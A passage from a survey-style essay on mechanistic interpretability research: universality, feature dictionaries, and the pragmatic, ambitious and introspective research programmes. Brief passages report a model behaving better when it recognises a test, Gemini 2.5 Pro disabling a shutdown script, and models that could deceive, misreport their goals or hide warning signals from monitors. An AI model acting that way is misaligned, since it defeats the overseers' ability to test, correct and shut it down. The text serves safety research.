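Researchers can also hold the architecture fixed and change the language of the training text. Zhang and colleagues compared English and Chinese models and found that they used much the same circuit for a grammatical process common to both languages, even when each model was trained on only one language. For a process that exists in only one of the languages, such as marking a verb's tense with an ending, multilingual models used additional components.

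Even shared heads can pass on different information in each language, as Franco and colleagues found with the indirect-object task.

### Two code models

Programming languages make such comparisons easier because their grammar provides a fixed list of constructs. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 constructs from Python and 57 from Rust. This design makes it possible to separate differences between the models from differences between the languages.

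For a construct such as the "for" loop, he wrote 50 prompts that contained a loop and varied everything else. He recorded which MLP units had an activation above 0.5 in size on all of them, and called this set A. He found a second set, B, with prompts where the word "for" occurred outside a loop, for instance in a comment. The central measure is the share of units that respond to the loop but not to the mere word:

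concept fraction = (number of units in A but not in B) / (number of units in A)

If A has 200 units and 150 of them are also in B, the concept fraction is 0.25.

Constructs with high fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the processing happened in different layers, with the fraction peaking around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the peak was in nearly the same place for both languages. The sets also grew differently from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active units in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. Wilam concludes that universality is a property of what models represent and not of how they organise the computation.

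The design usefully separates questions that a single similarity score would mix together. It suggests that someone who finds a circuit at a certain layer in one model should search every layer of the next. But the measure is crude. Wilam's circuits are sets of active units without the connections between them, so they don't show whether the two models compute anything in the same way. He also treated the outputs of MLP layers as neurons, a choice that Arora and colleagues criticise in earlier studies. And two models are too few to determine whether the differences come from the architecture, the training data or chance, as Wilam acknowledges.

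### Weak universality, and mostly in small models

Most of these results support weak universality. Networks that learn group operations use related methods with different matrices, Pythia models keep the same algorithm while the heads that implement it change, and Mamba forms an induction circuit out of different parts. The match between the features of Pythia and Mamba comes closest to supporting strong universality, but it is weaker for complex features than for simple ones. The variation in matrices between seeds is direct evidence against the strong form, at least in its strictest version. The code models are harder to classify, because a representation could have the same form in two models and still appear at different depths.

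Hardly any of this evidence comes from models near the frontier. The largest models studied had 410 million parameters in Trott's work, 2.8 billion in that of Tigges and colleagues, and about 7 billion in Wilam's. Successor heads have been found in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they are single components rather than whole circuits. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku describe a commercial model in far more detail, but they cover only that model, so they cannot show whether others work the same way.

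Trott notes that random seeds and intermediate checkpoints are unavailable for most models, and that the models researchers can study are not a representative sample of those that could exist. The basic control for a frontier model would be a second training run with a different seed, which would cost about as much as the first.

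## How the division shapes research programmes

The three areas suggest an order of work. A circuit in the 2020 sense connects features, so researchers have to find the features first, and they can compare two models' circuits only after mapping both. Some researchers have worked differently, including those who mapped the indirect-object circuit, who started with attention heads. But the order has shaped how laboratories plan their research, and some of the sharpest disagreements about strategy concern what to do if researchers never fully succeed in finding the features.

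### Anthropic's plan and the open dictionaries

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what he and his colleagues at Anthropic hoped to do once they had solved superposition, though he called the ideas extremely speculative. They hoped to use features and circuits as a foundation for checking broader claims about a model, much as a programmer can trace a program down to machine instructions but rarely works at that level.

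He gave an example to explain why researchers should start with the small parts. Image classifiers contain dog-head detectors, and the layers just before them contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together, these earlier detectors predict a dog's head very accurately, so a probe trained on their layer will find a "dog detector" even if the layer has no such feature. Researchers who start with a plausible hypothesis can therefore easily find evidence for it even when it is wrong.

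A large model might have too many features for anyone to read through, so Olah hoped they would turn out to be organised. Curve detectors, for instance, form a family whose members differ only in orientation. Some language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y", a family with two variables. If such a family covered 1,000 tokens in 20 languages, it would have 20,000 members, but one sentence would describe them all. If features are also universal, Olah wrote, each one gives researchers "a stable foothold in the future models we study".

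Anthropic's later publications mostly follow the order of features, circuits and universality. Its researchers studied superposition in toy models in 2022, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and published attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Universality, which requires comparing models, has received the least attention. Working in this order also means that problems in the study of features carry over to the study of circuits. For example, when a dictionary splits one feature into several latents, attribution graphs become hard to compare.

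Other laboratories have released dictionaries for open models, so researchers who use them can skip the first step. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gemma Scope 2 extends the collection to the Gemma 3 models and adds transcoders. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen models.

With these suites, a small research group can start with circuits and skip the expensive training. But many studies then depend on the same dictionary. If ten groups use one suite and all find that a model relies on a certain feature, they may all be reporting a quirk of that suite. This is a practical concern because Cho and colleagues found that the effect of removing a latent depends on the SAE family.

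### What small models can tell us about large ones

Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training). The model is usually small. A study of GPT-2 Small could matter for a frontier model if the frontier model contains the same mechanism, which requires universality, or if the researchers' method works on the frontier model even though the mechanism is different.

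Researchers often don't specify in their papers which of these they mean. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, and *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws. He thinks interpretability researchers usually want general laws but rarely say which models those laws cover. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, any of which might affect the mechanisms it learns.

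Trott proposes that a study should state which population of models it is about, why it examined the models it did, and in what respect the finding should generalise. For example, a claim about when previous-token heads form could hold for every Pythia model even if the heads end up in different layers. Trott limited his own study to the closely related Pythia models, reasoning that findings that do not generalise across them are unlikely to generalise anywhere else.

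Biderman and colleagues ask for something similar. Researchers who average over random seeds treat differences between seeds as noise, often without saying so. That assumption is reasonable for some questions, but they should state it and test it.

According to Trott, induction heads recur across models because their task is basic and defined in terms of tokens. By that standard, the mechanisms that matter most for safety seem less likely to recur. Deception, for example, is a human concept, and models might produce deceptive text in many different ways.

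Trott thinks this would still matter if software could analyse each new model from scratch, because researchers would need a way to make sense of all the resulting descriptions, and being able to predict which models share a mechanism would itself be a sign of progress. Olah expected that automation might prove necessary but hoped that people could do the essential analysis themselves. If one AI system audits another for safety, somebody still has to decide whether to trust the auditor.

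### The hope of a complete list

The most ambitious reason for starting with features is safety. Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately manipulate its users, but ordinary tests cannot establish this because they cover only a sample of possible inputs. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might help. Researchers cannot check every possible input, but they could perhaps go through a finite list of features and so say something about all of the model's behaviour. He described this as a vague idea that might well fail.

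The evidence has mostly made it look harder to list all of a model's features. Sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained, and a dangerous feature could be in that part. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds also contain different latents, so it is unclear how anyone would know that a list was complete.

Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough to reveal harmful behaviour. Suppose a model has one feature for "this user trusts me" and another for "a false answer would end the conversation sooner". Neither is alarming alone, but the model could cause harm by combining them. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and researchers would have to consider larger combinations too, so they would also need to understand circuits or find the kind of organisation among features that Olah hoped for.

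AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises a broader objection. It argues that people cannot spell out how they make their own decisions, and that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. On this view, it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of steps humans can follow. The objection is strong against an explanation that one person could hold in their head, but weaker against a large, well-organised catalogue, since people use databases without reading them in full.

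Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has lowered his aim. According to the summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that developers also use other safety techniques. Taken literally, that could mean missing almost one occurrence in five. This might be good enough for monitoring, where one check can catch what another misses, but it would not be enough to show that a model never does something.

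### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Later in 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say they now choose problems by how much the answers would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence. They measure progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a long-term goal.

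Part of their reason is that they spent much of 2024 studying SAEs. They had hoped to get an interpretable description of any activation, and they measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active latents. In hindsight, they saw that although a perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a somewhat smaller error would let researchers do.

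They learned more from tasks that could prove them wrong. For example, they had predicted that probes built on SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the probes performed poorly. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge. They were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team concluded that SAEs were worth using but did not justify the amount of research going into them.

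In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team needed only one direction and did not have to explain how the model recognises a test. Directions from SAEs worked no better, although researchers had hoped they would be cleaner.

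Sometimes the team studies a model without looking inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task, they read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

The three areas matter much less under this approach. A direction that corrects a test is useful whether or not it is a fundamental unit, and a team that works directly on frontier models depends less on universality. The DeepMind team advises against open-ended exploration in toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, since researchers may end up studying quirks that do not generalise. They think most findings about today's models will matter mainly for showing which methods work. They also say their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

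The team acknowledges that this choice has risks. Researchers who optimise for a proxy task can succeed at it without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector might catch every model that writes "I should lie now" but miss one that deceives strategically. One reader objected that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin by asking how they would be useful within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many will, because they enjoy it. It recommends setting a time limit for an exploration, often about two weeks, and then checking whether it has been productive.

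### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, he says, programmers often discover that they had made several wrong assumptions. He also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working.

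Gao agrees that researchers need to measure their progress, but he wants them to measure understanding itself. In one of his tests, researchers use the explanation of a feature to predict the feature's activations, replace the real values in the model with those predictions, and see whether performance drops. If the explanation is "fires on words for cold things", the predicted activation would be high on "ice" and zero on "table". Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so Gao recommends starting with weaker versions and gradually making them stricter.

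As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit with circuits from weight-sparse models. The older circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In a weight-sparse model, his team explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test was also somewhat stricter, because Gao's team computed the mean-ablation averages over the whole range of training text instead of over similar sentences.

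The comparison is imperfect, as Gao concedes, because his team built models that were easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied GPT-2 Small without modifying it. Neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are also much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

Gao hopes to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, and to use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. This plan requires some lessons to carry over from each model to the next. Those lessons could be about methods or recurring patterns, so the circuits need not be identical. Barez and colleagues caution that results from the ambitious programme still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

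Readers of the post disputed whether full understanding is possible. One argued that answering even a single question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Approximate answers are difficult too, because when researchers remove one attention head, others can take over, as the backup name movers do. Another reader supported Gao, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas someone who understood the signal's cause could correct that cause directly.

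The two programmes are closer in practice than their names suggest. The DeepMind team welcomes complicated methods if they beat simple ones on an important task, and Gao thinks empirical feedback is essential. They mainly disagree about whether a good score on today's safety problems or a faithful explanation of a small model is the better sign that research is on the right path.

### Starting from weights, training or words

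Some research does not begin with features at all. *Parameter decomposition* divides up the network's weights. If W stands for all of them, the method looks for components that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Parameter decomposition requires that the network need only a few components for any given input and that each component be simple. To test a decomposition, researchers remove the components that an input supposedly does not need and check that the output stays the same. In the first papers on the method, from 2025, they tried this on toy models. Gao considers two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, to be a promising alternative to his own approach.

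Such a component is hard to place in the three areas. It does part of the computation, so it resembles a small circuit, but researchers can find it without first listing the features it reads and writes. If the method works on large models, it would avoid the SAE assumption that activations are sums of feature directions. Researchers would still have to work out what each component does, and two training runs might well produce different components.

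Most interpretability researchers ask why a finished model gave a particular answer. Biderman and colleagues want them to study training dynamics and ask why the model developed that behaviour. They measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, changing course during training when something is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably gives the desired result. Developers can predict a language model's overall loss quite well from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they can't do the same for most safety-relevant behaviour.

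Circuits may help with such predictions. When induction heads form, they cause a visible bump in the model's training loss curve. Olah speculated that other circuits leave similar traces, and that some can form only after simpler ones exist. If researchers knew which circuits depend on which, they might be able to explain the order in which a model learns things and how loss falls as models get larger.

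Other work on training involves neither features nor circuits. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biological material from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The study provides some evidence about how capabilities arise, but doesn't show where in the network they would have been.

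Researchers have also started asking models to describe their own processing in words. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) cites the limits of neurons and SAE latents as one motivation. Some researchers fine-tune a model to report its own goals and tendencies, while others train a second model to translate the first model's activations into language. Both methods produce sentences that people can read without knowing what a latent is.

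The sentence may be false, however. Barez and colleagues explain that a model can produce a plausible account just because its training text is full of people explaining their reasoning. Its answer can also change with the wording of the question, and a capable model might deliberately misreport its goals. Training can make such reports more accurate, but a model saying it has no hidden goal is not enough to show that it has none.

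Researchers can use features and circuits to check a model's explanations of its answers. If an explanation attributes an answer to a certain fact, they can replace the model's internal representation of that fact and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model's explanations as hypotheses to test by other methods.

### Other ways to divide the field

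The division into features, circuits and universality sorts research by subject, while other schemes sort it by procedure, community or purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. In concept-based work, they choose a concept first and look for the parts that represent it.

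This scheme makes testing a separate stage, whereas the division into three areas makes it easy to treat a latent with a convincing label as a finished result. It also leaves open what the parts should be, so it accommodates parameter decomposition as well as SAEs. But researchers can complete all three steps on a single model without asking whether another model works the same way.

Zou and colleagues drew a related contrast in *Representation Engineering* (2023) by calling their approach "top-down". They start with a high-level concept such as honesty, compare a model's activations on prompts that differ in it, and use the resulting direction to monitor or steer the model. Classifying both this and training an SAE as feature research hides an important difference in how their evidence can go wrong. Olah's dog-detector example shows that working from the top down may only find something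 that correlates with the concept. Steering reduces that risk by testing whether the direction changes the model's behaviour, although the direction may also change other things.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning covers research that explains a network through cause and effect, and the broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. In its two cultural meanings, the word refers either to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, or to interpretability research in general.

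The cultural meanings matter because the history of the three areas is largely the history of one community. Researchers in natural language processing published many probing studies between 2016 and 2019, before the essay that introduced the three claims appeared in 2020. According to Barez and colleagues, the research communities often treated their work as separate even when they asked related questions. Someone who starts the history with the 2020 essay can easily overlook what the earlier researchers learned, including their warnings about what a successful probe does not show. But a reader cannot tell from a paper's community whether it makes a claim about one model or about all of them.

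Barez and colleagues sort research into six orientations by its goals. *Pragmatic* interpretability corresponds to the DeepMind team's programme, and *ambitious* interpretability to Gao's. *Developmental* interpretability tries to explain how models learn, and *interpretability across time* uses that knowledge to predict and control what they become. *Introspective* interpretability has models explain themselves, and *automated* interpretability uses software to do analysis that people cannot do at scale. The table shows where some of this work falls.

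| Research | Closest of the three areas | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness | Features | Pragmatic |
| Training weight-sparse models | Circuits | Between ambitious and pragmatic |
| Having a language model label SAE latents | Features | Automated |
| Tracking circuits through training in several Pythia models | Circuits and universality | Across time |
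| Removing dangerous material from training data | None | Across time |
| Training a model to report its hidden goals | None | Introspective |

The orientations help explain why two researchers might disagree about whether the same SAE is any good. An incomplete dictionary may be acceptable for monitoring a model next month, but not for showing that a model has no hidden goals. The orientations also show trade-offs between programmes. Barez and colleagues rate introspective methods high on scalability and low on robustness to deception, and ambitious methods the other way round. These ratings are the survey's judgements, and nobody has measured these properties on a common scale.

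Sorting research by its goals makes shared weaknesses harder to see. A pragmatic team, an ambitious team and an automated pipeline may all rely on the same dictionary of latents, and if that dictionary merges two features, all three will make the same error. The older division into features, circuits and universality makes this dependence obvious because it places the study of features before the work that depends on it.

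Universality is also no longer an area of research. Barez and colleagues list it as a hypothesis, alongside linear representation, superposition and the idea that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Researchers of any orientation can test it, and calling it a hypothesis avoids suggesting that shared features and circuits must exist. But none of the six orientations focuses mainly on comparing models, so a researcher choosing among them could easily leave that work to others.
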